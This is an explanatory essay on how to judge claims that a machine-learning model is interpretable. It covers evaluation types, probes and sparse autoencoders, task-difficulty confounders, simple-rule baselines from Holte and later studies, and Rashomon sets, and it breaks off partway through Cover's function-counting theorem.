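# What evidence shows that a model is interpretable

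## What does it mean to call a model interpretable, and what could count as evidence?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. A model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. Given input features such as a patient's age, blood pressure and test results, it might return a probability of death. Some models are small enough to write on an index card. Others, such as the neural networks behind image classifiers and chatbots, have millions or billions of fitted numbers, called parameters, and people learn little by reading them one at a time.

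People usually ask for interpretability when a good score on test data does not settle whether a model is safe to use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care most urgently would have given those patients less of the treatment that kept them alive. This problem did not show up in the model's accuracy, but anyone who could see how the model used asthma would have had a reason to question it.

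There is little agreement on what makes a model interpretable. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to put something in terms a human can understand. This definition does not specify which human, or how to check that they understand. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) proposes a formal theory, but still describes the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) criticizes papers for using the term to mean different things and for typically not supporting their claims by measuring how people perform on a controlled task.

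### Readable models and explained models

Researchers can make a model understandable in two ways. They can restrict its form in advance so that people can understand it just by reading it, which makes the model interpretable by design. Common forms are a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes/no questions) and a sum of a few weighted features. Alternatively, they can train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method to explain it, which is called post-hoc explanation.

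Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the by-design route as an optimisation problem. From a class of allowed models, choose the model *f* that minimises

(1/*n*) Σ Loss(*f*, *zᵢ*) + *C* · Penalty(*f*)

Here *z₁* to *zₙ* are the training examples, the loss measures error, the penalty grows as the model gets harder to read, and *C* sets how much accuracy the designer will trade for readability. For a decision tree, the penalty can be the number of leaves, the end points where the tree gives its answer. Somebody has to decide what the penalty counts, and the optimisation does not test that decision. Rudin and colleagues themselves warn against equating interpretability with sparsity, the use of few features or few parts. Sparsity usually helps with a table of meaningful columns, such as age and number of past strokes. It makes little sense for photographs,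 where a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand.

Post-hoc explanations can lack faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. For example, US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict reoffending. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the approximation, and wrongly inferred that race must matter in the same way in COMPAS itself. Faithfulness is also not enough, because an explanation can be correct but too coarse to be very informative, as Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*.

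Researchers have long disagreed about whether to prefer models that are interpretable by design or post-hoc explanations of other models. Rudin and colleagues want interpretable models used wherever the stakes are high and such a model is possible, which they think is far more often than people assume. Moshkovitz and colleagues share the preference, but note that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

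### What "understanding the model" can mean

Lipton uses "transparency" for understanding how a model works, as opposed to receiving an account of it afterwards, and splits it into three senses.

Simulatability is the strictest sense of interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. The definition can apply to the whole model or to a single prediction. A balanced decision tree with a thousand leaves is far too big to hold in mind, but any single prediction takes only about ten questions. Experimenters have since measured simulatability by how well a person predicts the model's output on a new input.

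Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, as when a node in a decision tree corresponds to "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton is wary of this criterion because a weight can look meaningful even when its sign depends on which other features the model includes. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive if the model leaves out old age and immune deficiency, because vulnerable people get vaccinated more, and negative if it includes them.

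Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. We can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but we have no such guarantee for a deep neural network on a new problem.

A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. A linear model with ten thousand features is still algorithmically transparent, but no person can simulate it. If its features are elaborate combinations of raw measurements, it is not decomposable either. Lipton therefore concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

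*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen "interpretable" methods on 216 datasets and labelled each by the main sense, among those Lipton distinguishes, in which it is interpretable. Decision trees went under simulatability, and additive models (sums of one curve per feature) under decomposability. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict by looking up the most similar stored examples, went under algorithmic transparency. The methods are therefore called interpretable for very different reasons. The study compares them mainly on predictive performance and does not rank them by interpretability, since no objective scale covers such different kinds of model.

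### Who has to do the understanding

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests by how close they come to real use.

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" uses the term "application-grounded evaluation" for the test closest to actual use, in which real users perform the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. A good baseline is how much an explanation written by another person helps on the same task.

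Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people, using a simplified task that laypeople can do. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what change to an input would change the prediction.

Functionally grounded evaluation computes a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, which is cheaper than running experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical, but they consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks understanding. This is hard to show. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) collects studies that disagree on whether smaller models are more interpretable, in part because some measured how easily people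 could parse a model and others took account of what people already knew about the subject. Showing that an algorithm finds smaller trees therefore doesn't show that people understand those trees better.

Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the claim should match the type of evaluation, so applying their rule requires knowing what the claim is.

### Three claims and twenty flowers

A paper that prints a tidy tree, or a striking picture of a network's insides, and calls the result interpretable could be claiming any of these:

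- People understand this trained model.
- This type of model, or this method of explanation, gives people understanding.
- This task has a simple solution.

The evidence needed depends on whether "interpretable" describes a trained model, a type of model or method, or a task. For a trained model, people should be able to say what it will do on inputs they have not seen. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, similarly treats understanding as the ability to use knowledge of those mechanisms to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. For a type of model or a method, the evidence must include results across many tasks, including some where rival types fail. For a task, one simple model that predicts well is enough.

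An invented example shows how easy it is to confuse the three. A botanist measures the petals of ten flowers from each of two species. The petals are 12 to 18 mm long in species A and 31 to 45 mm long in species B.

A decision tree trained on these flowers tests only whether the petal is shorter than 24.5 mm, halfway across the gap between 18 and 31 mm, and classifies all twenty correctly. A linear model computes *w* × length + *b* and outputs "B" when the result is above zero. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −24.5, it applies the same rule, and any linear model that classifies all twenty correctly must have its cut-off in that gap.

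A neural network with one hidden layer of a hundred units has 301 parameters, none of which means anything to a reader. But it has only one input, so the botanist can feed it every length from 10 to 50 mm and note where its answer changes. If the network classifies the twenty flowers correctly, the answer has to change between 18 and 31 mm, and after ordinary training it would probably change only once. If it changes at 24 mm, the post-hoc explanation of the network is "shorter than 24 mm means species A", which is practically the same rule as the tree.

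So the readable rule doesn't favour trees over networks, because the network yielded it too. It also doesn't favour the botanist's method of sweeping through the inputs, which would be hopeless with forty features instead of one. The rule describes the network's answers between 10 and 50 mm but leaves its 301 parameters as obscure as before. It is fair to say that people understand the one-question tree, but this is because the task needed only one question. If the species had overlapped, the same algorithm might have grown a tree with ten leaves.

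The agreement among the three models does support the claim about the task. Someone who had never seen the models could have drawn the same line from the list of measurements. That can be worth knowing, since a botanist who can sort these flowers with a one-line rule has no reason to run a neural network. Rudin and colleagues remark that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, one would throw out the black box and keep the explanation.

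### When a straight line is enough

The flowers are easy because the two species are linearly separable. Label one class *y* = +1 and the other *y* = −1, and write *x* for an example's list of features. The classes are linearly separable if some weights *w* and some number *b* satisfy

*yᵢ*(*w* · *xᵢ* + *b*) > 0 for every example *i*.

The boundary is a cut-off point with one feature, a straight line with two, and a plane with three. With more than three, it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in more dimensions.

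A linear model can't separate the two species if we change the example slightly. Suppose the botanist records only whether petals are long (1) or short (0) and whether they are wide (1) or narrow (0). Species B is every flower with exactly one of the two properties, long or wide, and species A is every other flower. A linear model that scores B above zero and A below zero would need *w₁* + *b* > 0 and *w₂* + *b* > 0 for B flowers, and *b* < 0 and *w₁* + *w₂* + *b* < 0 for A flowers. Adding the B conditions gives *w₁* + *w₂* + 2*b* > 0, but adding the A conditions gives *w₁* + *w₂* + 2*b* < 0, so no choice of *w₁*, *w₂* and *b* can satisfy all four.

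This is the first task on which the models behave differently. The linear model fails whatever its weights, while the tree has to test both features and ends with four leaves. If all four combinations of the features are equally common, a post-hoc method that scored each feature separately would rate both as useless, even though together they determine the species.

### Looking inside a network

With large networks the object of study is often the computation in the middle. A network works in layers, and the numbers that each layer passes on are its activations. A quantity that the network computes internally, or that a tool extracts from its activations, is a latent. Nobody measured it and it arrives without a name, which is what sets it apart from an input feature like petal length. (Many papers call latents "features" as well. Sharkey and colleagues note that the word already refers to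 several different ideas.)

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. When the probe is linear, perfect accuracy means that the labelled activations are linearly separable, so the flower problem applies to activations too. Sharkey and colleagues also stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the network's output.

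A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector *h* as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, *h* ≈ Σ *zⱼ* *dⱼ*. Each entry, called a latent, has a direction *dⱼ* in activation space, and *zⱼ* measures how strongly the latent is active. The dictionary usually has many more entries than *h* has dimensions, and training pushes nearly all the *zⱼ* to zero. Researchers then try to name each latent by looking at the texts that activate it. The approximation loses some of the information in *h*. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues cite, replacing GPT-4's activations with a 16-million-latent SAE's approximations made its predictions about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

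A circuit is a subset of a network's components that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by switching components off, or by replacing their activations with those from another input, and observing how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues criticise this work as "streetlight interpretability" because researchers deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. Attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well.

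Interpretability tools address different questions. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a progression from whether a property is encoded, to whether a component causes a behaviour, to what algorithm connects input to behaviour. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the prompts tested. This does not show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new attempts to trick the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges four families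 of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and finds that none meets all three standards.

### A problem of confounding

If a researcher fits a decision tree and finds it easy to read, the choice of model may not be the reason. The difficulty of the task, the number of features and the amount of data also affect how understandable the result looks, and a single demonstration does not separate these confounders from the effect of the model.

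The difficulty of the test can strongly affect how interpretable a model appears. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that strongly or weakly activate one unit of an image network, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would score 50%. With natural photographs as the explanation, people scored about 80% across nine networks, but the two new images had the most extreme activations in the whole dataset. When the experimenters repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, scores dropped sharply, even though the networks and explanations were unchanged. With computer-generated images as the explanation, scores fell close to chance. Units that people predicted well in the easy version did not reliably stay predictable in the harder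 ones.

The choice of features can also change which explanation method scores higher. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) had 796 people look at explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices and pick the more accurate model. With 19 numeric features, people chose correctly 55.1% of the time with explanations from ridge regression, a plain linear model, and 52.6% of the time with SHAP, a post-hoc method that gives each feature a share of the prediction. After the experimenters added eight features, most of them yes/no categories, the score for ridge fell to 46.7% and the score for SHAP rose to 69.5%. The control group, who saw random feature weights, scored 49.5% in the first version and 60.2% in the second, though their explanations contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these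 people picked the model with the smaller displayed error, a strategy that gives the right answer on five items out of ten in one version and six in the other.

The botanist's study has all the same weaknesses. The species are separable, there is only one feature to inspect, and she measured only twenty flowers, so the 13 mm gap might close if she measured two hundred. If she publishes only the tree, her readers cannot tell which of these facts produced the one-line rule, or whether using a tree contributed to it at all.

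## When does a simple model succeed only because the task is easy?

A reader who suspects that a readable model scores well only because the task is easy can test an even simpler model on the same data. If a botanist with forty measurements per flower publishes a readable decision tree, the reader can check how well the best single measurement does alone. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) reports the results of this check on the datasets that machine-learning researchers then used to compare algorithms.

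### One-question rules against full trees

Holte's program, 1R, learns rules that use only one input feature. For each feature, it assigns to each value the most common class among the training examples with that value. This gives one candidate rule per feature, and 1R keeps the one with the fewest errors on the training data. It treats a missing value as a separate value.

A numeric feature such as a blood measurement might have a different value for every patient, and a rule with one entry per patient would just memorise the training set. 1R therefore divides the feature's range into intervals. Every interval except the last must contain more than a set number of examples of one class, which was six for most datasets and three for the two smallest.

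The competitor was C4, then a state-of-the-art program for learning decision trees. Holte used 16 datasets: fourteen from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and altered versions of two of them. The smallest had 47 examples and the largest 8,124. Both programs trained on a random two-thirds of each dataset and predicted the rest, and the scores are averages over 25 such splits. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on seven of the datasets, with the mean over all 16:

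| Dataset | Majority guess | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Heart disease | 54.5 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Iris flowers | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Congressional votes | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Soybean disease | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |
| Mean of all 16 | 60.0 | 80.2 | 85.9 |

On average, 1R, which classifies examples using a single feature, achieved about 20 of the 26 percentage points of accuracy that C4 gained over always guessing the most common class. The mean gap between 1R and C4 was 5.7 points across all the datasets, but 3.1 points on the 14 datasets other than chess and soybean. In each of those two, only one feature has more values than there are classes, so a rule on a single feature can divide the examples only coarsely.

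C4's trees were also simpler to use than they looked. Their longest branches averaged 6.6 questions, but a typical example took only 2.3 to classify. On the breast cancer data, C4 sometimes returned a tree with no questions, which is easy to read but always predicts the more common class.

A readable tree can be misleading if it isn't compared with a simpler model. Holte cites a published tree for the voting dataset that has 12 leaves and 88.2% accuracy. It fits on a page, and someone could easily have presented it as an interpretable model with good accuracy. But 1R's rule has only three leaves and scores 95.2%. That score depends heavily on one feature, the vote on freezing physicians' fees. When Holte deleted it, 1R's accuracy fell to 86.8% and C4's to 89.4%.

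### What Holte concluded, and Elomaa's reply

Holte concluded that the gap was small because of the datasets, where the classes happen to line up closely with the values of one feature. A poor learner could also have produced a small gap, but C4 did better on these datasets than most systems in the literature, and pruning had not made its trees less accurate.

Holte looked into the datasets' histories to see whether researchers had made them easy. He judged nine to be, or very likely to be, representative of real problems, and five had no published history. Only chess and soybean seemed to have features that specialists had designed or selected to make learning easier, and 1R did worst on those two. So very simple rules are enough for a kind of problem that often comes up in practice. Holte did not extend this conclusion to what he called "hard" problems, such as predicting a protein's structure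 from its amino acid sequence.

In a second experiment, Holte computed how accurate 1R would have been if it had always kept the candidate rule that did best on the test data. This upper bound was only 2.1 points below C4 on average. Holte pointed out that when a method is already near its upper bound on every available dataset, no experiment on those datasets can detect an improvement in how it selects its answer. He proposed that new methods should have to beat the one-feature rule rather than the majority guess.

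Elomaa (1994), in *In Defense of C4.5*, replied that the difference between 1R and C4.5 is small in absolute terms but still significant. Elomaa also questioned how representative the datasets were, and found some significant differences between the best possible one-level and multilevel trees. The mushroom dataset, where the task is to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, is a good argument for Elomaa's view. 1R misclassifies 1.6% of the mushrooms and C4 misclassifies none, and few people would accept those errors for a shorter rule.

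*Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) later compared trees with no questions, one level of questions and two levels on 15 datasets. Usually the first level added the most accuracy, but on four datasets the second clearly added more. Accuracy on chess rose from 52.2% with no questions to 66.1% with one level and 86.9% with two. On heart disease it rose from 54.5% to 70.9%, then fell to 67.1% because the second level made the tree worse at predicting new patients. These patterns can't be inferred from the size of the final tree.

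### How much of the attainable gain is left

The pattern is not peculiar to one-feature rules. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, took ten randomly selected datasets and compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates classes with a flat boundary, with the best result he could find in the literature. He calculated the share of the attainable improvement that the linear method achieves:

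(*m₀* − *m_L*) / (*m₀* − *m_T*)

where *m₀* is the error rate of the majority guess, *m_L* that of the linear method and *m_T* that of the best method. On an image segmentation dataset the three error rates were 76.0%, 8.3% and 1.4%, so the linear method achieved 67.7 of 74.6 points, or 91%. Across the ten datasets the share ranged from 85% to 100%.

Hand explains this with diminishing returns, which he illustrates with a simple case. Suppose that each of *d* features has correlation *τ* with the outcome and *ρ* with every other feature. After some algebra, the share of the outcome's variance that a linear model can explain is

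*dτ²* / (1 + (*d* − 1)*ρ*)

One feature explains a share of *τ²*. Adding more features raises the share, but never above *τ²*/*ρ*. With *ρ* = 0.9, the first feature gets 90% of what any number of features could get, because the others mostly repeat it. This result assumes that the features overlap. Stine's *Comment*, a response to Hand, agrees that simple models achieve a lot but notes that one can easily construct cases where later variables explain the most. The flowers whose species depends on length and width together are an extreme case.

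Friedman (2006), in another response, *Comment*, interpreted the same ten results very differently. In more than half of them, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on the segmentation data it made nearly six times as many. Friedman argued that if a machine that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail, whatever share of the attainable gain the machine achieves. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, accepted that the ratio of error rates might be the sensible measure for postcodes, where conditions are fairly stable. But he still thought progress had been smaller than people imagined, partly because changing conditions can outweigh small gains in many other applications.

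I think both measures are legitimate but serve different purposes. A post office choosing a machine should count errors, while a researcher testing whether a benchmark can distinguish between methods should look at how much improvement is left after the simplest method.

### A baseline ladder

An invented example shows how to do this. A hospital team proposes a new kind of interpretable model to predict which patients will be readmitted, and tests it on 500 patients. The team also runs three other models:

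| Model | Accuracy | Correct out of 500 | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 70% | 350 | |
| Best single rule | 84% | 420 | 14 points |
| Proposed interpretable model | 86% | 430 | 2 points |
| Black box | 87% | 435 | 1 point |

People can read the proposed model, and it scores only one point below the black box, which would look excellent if the team published only the last two rows. The first two rows make this much less impressive. The majority guess is the floor, the score of a trivial method with no access to what one claims to interpret (for a probe, what the network has learned). The headroom is the distance from the floor to the best achievable score, which is 17 points here if no model can beat the black box. The single rule alone gains 14 of those points. Any reasonable method that finds this rule will score between 84% and 87%, whether or not its designers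 had a good idea.

Even the two-point gain over the single rule is uncertain. Suppose the proposed model and the rule disagree on 40 patients, and the proposed model is correct on 25 of them. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 15% of the time.

The proposed model may still be easier to use than the black box, and the hospital has learned that one rule provides most of the available gain in accuracy. But the benchmark barely distinguishes between methods, so it provides very little evidence for this one. The conclusion also depends on the top row. If someone found a model with 97% accuracy, the headroom would be 27 points, the single rule would supply only about half of it, and the proposed model would no longer look close to the best.

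On Holte's chess data, accuracy is roughly 52% for guessing, 66% for a tree with one level of questions, 87% for a tree with two, and 99% for C4. A readable model that scored 98% on this data would have done something that very small trees cannot. But a chess expert designed the features for use with a tree-learning program, so success with a tree might not carry over to a less processed description of the board.

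### Rounded checklists on 22 datasets

Later studies used more datasets and better simple models. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) built checklists that a person can add up mentally. They select a few features one at a time, fit a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability), then rescale the weights and round them to small integers.

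In the main example, the checklist predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. A defendant aged 21 to 25 gets 6 points and one aged 31 to 50 gets 2, and one previous missed date adds 6. If the court releases everyone below 10.5 points, a 35-year-old with one missed date has 8 points and goes free, but a 22-year-old with the same record has 12 and must post bail. On data from 165,000 cases, such two-feature rules performed almost identically to a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that used 64 features.

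Jung and colleagues then tested the procedure on 22 UCI datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Checklists with at most five features and weights from −3 to 3 had a mean AUC of 87%, roughly the same as logistic regression on all the features. Random forests given all the features, an average of 38 per dataset, had a mean AUC of 92%.

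By Hand's measure, the checklists achieved 37 of the 42 points that random forests gained over guessing. By Friedman's, they ranked 13% of pairs wrongly, compared with 8% for random forests, which is over 60% more mistakes. Jung and colleagues kept only tasks that a person could plausibly learn from the given features, which excluded, for example, images represented as pixels. They say that this limits their conclusions. Several of Holte's datasets, including mushrooms and the congressional votes, are also among the 22, so the two studies are not independent evidence about prediction problems in general.

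They also offer a mathematical reason why rounding costs so little. Suppose that the full model's scores follow a normal distribution with the same variance in each class, and that simplifying the model adds random noise to those scores. If *γ* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within a class, then

AUC of the simple rule = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + *γ*) )

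where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a full model at 90% and *γ* = 0.1, the simple rule has an AUC of about 89%. With *γ* = 1 it drops to about 82%, so the theorem explains the success of simple rules only where the simplification really does change the scores little.

### Sixteen readable models on 216 datasets

The January 2026 comparison by Billa and colleagues is much larger. It tested nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, and seven on 79 classification datasets, where the task is to choose between two classes. The methods included IGANN, a neural network built to be readable. The study left out synthetic datasets and limited ordinary decision trees to six levels to keep them readable.

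In regression the methods differed clearly. Explainable boosting machines, additive models that sometimes include a few terms for pairs of features, did best. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close, and plain linear models were near the bottom. In classification the boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank.

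Billa and colleagues then asked which properties of a dataset predict how well the methods do on it. They trained a random forest to predict the methods' average score from a description of the dataset. In regression it explained 64% of the variation in scores (*R²* = 0.64), and three properties mattered most:

- how closely an example's outcome matches that of its nearest neighbour
- how strongly the best single feature correlates with the outcome
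- how well a linear model fits

The number of features mattered much less. When one feature correlated strongly with the outcome, all the methods performed similarly, as Holte's results would suggest.

In classification, the same approach explained only 28% of the variation, and it almost never predicted which of two methods would perform better. So a researcher with a classification dataset can't rely on such descriptions to show that the task is hard enough to be a good test. Running the simple models is safer.

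Billa and colleagues consider their benchmark unsaturated because there is a gap between the best and worst methods on many datasets. This reassures me less for classification, where naive Bayes may account for part of the gap. The study also has no black-box baseline, so we can't use it to determine how much performance is lost by using only readable models.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

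If simple models do well on so many tables of data, there may be a general reason. One theory starts from the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. (In Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four people describe the same crime in incompatible ways.)

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set formally. Let *F* be a class of models, *L̂*(*f*) the error of model *f* on the training data, *f̂* the model in *F* with the lowest such error, and *θ* ≥ 0 a small tolerance. Then the Rashomon set is

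*R*(*F*, *θ*) = { *f* ∈ *F* : *L̂*(*f*) ≤ *L̂*(*f̂*) + *θ* }

and, for a finite class, the Rashomon ratio is

|*R*(*F*, *θ*)| / |*F*|

the fraction of all models in the class that are nearly as good as the best. (For a continuous class, volumes replace the counts.) If a class has 1,000 trees, the best has an error of 20%, and 30 trees have an error of at most 21%, then with a tolerance of one point the set contains 30 trees and the ratio is 3%.

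Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise in the outcomes leads to simple models in four steps.

1. **Noise makes measured error more variable.** Suppose that each label has a probability *q* < ½ of being flipped at random. A model with error *L* on clean labels then has error *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*L*. With *L* = 10% and *q* = 20%, this is 26%. Since each prediction is either right or wrong, the variance of the loss is the error times one minus the error, which rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

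2. **Higher variance makes training error a worse guide.** For *n* training examples, the paper proves an upper limit on how far the true error of a good model can exceed its training error, with high probability. The main term grows with √(*σ²*/*n*), where *σ²* is the largest variance among the good models. If the variance goes from 0.09 to 0.19 and nothing else changes, that term grows by about 46%.

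3. **The analyst chooses a simpler class of models.** Complex models now fit the training data much better than new data. An analyst who checks this on held-out data will restrict the model, for example by allowing fewer levels in a tree. When the researchers added label noise to four real datasets, the best tree depth did go down.

4. **The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio.** As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones. The paper proves this under certain assumptions and finds larger ratios for simpler classes on 19 datasets.

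A large Rashomon set makes it likely that an even simpler model will also do well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric argument for this. It assumes that every complex model has a simple model within some small distance *δ*, meaning that the two make similar predictions. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold many separate balls of radius *δ*, each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls. The conclusion depends on the distance assumption. Shallow trees can approximate many deeper trees well, but not every function.

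The formula in step 1 also gives a more direct reason for ties. When labels flip with probability *q*, the difference between two models' error rates shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*q*. Suppose a complex model has an error of 10% on clean labels and a simple one has 14%. With 20% of labels flipped, their errors are 26% and 28.4%, so the gap falls from 4 points to 2.4. With a tolerance of 3 points, the simple model is now in the Rashomon set, although it has not improved.

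Whether the simple model is as good as the complex one depends on where the noise comes from. If the outcome itself is unpredictable, such as whether someone will commit a crime in the next two years, no model can recover the lost accuracy, and the two are tied for practical purposes. If the noise comes from clerks entering the wrong diagnosis, the simple model really is 4 points worse at diagnosing patients, and the test data understate the gap.

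### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability?

Breiman thought accurate prediction generally required complex models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that the effect Breiman named undermines this view, because when many different models are equally good, some are likely to be simple. According to Rudin, Breiman saw a trade-off because the simple models he had in mind were linear models and trees built by his 1984 algorithm, CART, which does not search for the best overall tree. Modern computers can find much better small trees.

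One example that supports Rudin's side is a dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition to explain black boxes. The organisers thought no model could be both interpretable and accurate on it. Rudin and colleagues report accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8% for seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network. A single tree with seven leaves reaches about 72%. This fact about the problem is useful to a lender, because the seven-leaf tree is accurate enough and staff can check every decision it makes.

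Readable models can also help people fix the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid from messy records, some from the 1880s. In an August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin recalls that engineers who could read the simple models helped correct both the models and the data, and that accuracy then rose well above that of the black boxes. A benchmark with fixed data would not measure this advantage.

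The claim's proponents acknowledge that it has limits. If a complicated function determines the labels without any noise, the Rashomon set can be tiny. Rudin classes image recognition and language as non-noisy problems, where very complex neural networks dominate. Models can also tie when there is little noise. Rudin and colleagues note that almost any method does well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the classes are far apart. A tie is therefore weak evidence about the methods, whether all of them do well or none can.

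The FICO results show that the task has a simple solution, but they give little reason to prefer one interpretable method over another. A two-layer additive model that Rudin helped develop has the highest score, 73.8%, while ordinary logistic regression scores 73.1%, and both figures vary by about two points between test sets. Friedman advises readers of such comparisons to ignore the apparent winner, since researchers often have a favourite and know best how to tune it. Rudin also criticises as suspect the tiny improvements that used to fill the tables of machine-learning papers. Anyone who dismisses a half-point gain for a new black box should also dismiss one for a new rule list.

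Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes, even on tabular data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves, and calls this a real loss of accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as contentious, partly because there is no objective measure of interpretability. Without one, people can disagree about whether there is a trade-off just because they disagree about whether an additive model with 40 curves is interpretable.

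Methods with similar accuracy can still produce models of different sizes. In the comparison by Billa and colleagues, an algorithm that searches for optimal sparse trees did about as well as ordinary tree learning, or very slightly worse, but its trees had far fewer nodes. That is evidence for the algorithm even on datasets where the two methods are about equally accurate, provided that people also find the smaller trees easier to understand.

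## Why can few examples make almost anything look separable?

A linear model could separate the botanist's twenty flowers by species using petal length alone. If she had taken forty measurements of each flower, a linear model could have separated them perfectly even if she had assigned the species names by tossing a coin. A perfect fit means very little when there are few examples and many features, and we can calculate how likely one is to occur by chance.

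### Cover's function-counting theorem

If each of *N* points with *d* features randomly gets one of two labels, there are 2ᴺ possible labellings. A theorem published by the information theorist Thomas Cover in 1965 counts how many of these a linear model with an intercept (the number *b* in *w* · *x* + *b*) can separate. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than *d* of them. With two features, this means that no three points lie on one line.

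Let *S*(*N*, *d*) be the number of separable labellings, and add one new point to the *N* existing ones. Any separable labelling of the old points still works if we give the new point the label of whichever side it falls on. The new point can take *either* label only if some hyperplane separates the old points and also passes through the new one, because a tiny shift then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a fixed point uses up one degree of freedom, so there are *S*(*N*, *d* − 1) such labellings. Therefore

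*S*(*N* + 1, *d*) = *S*(*N*, *d*) + *S*(*N*, *d* − 1)

A single point can have either label, so *S*(1, *d*) = 2. With no features, the model has only its intercept and must give every point the same label, so *S*(*N*, 0) = 2. Pascal's triangle follows the same recurrence, and the solution is twice a sum of binomial coefficients. Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the probability that a random labelling is separable:

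*P* = 2¹⁻ᴺ × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d*)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This is also the probability of getting at most *d* heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For ten points:

| Features | Sum of coefficients, out of 512 | Probability that random labels are separable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2% |
| 2 | 46 | 9% |
| 4 | 256 | 50% |
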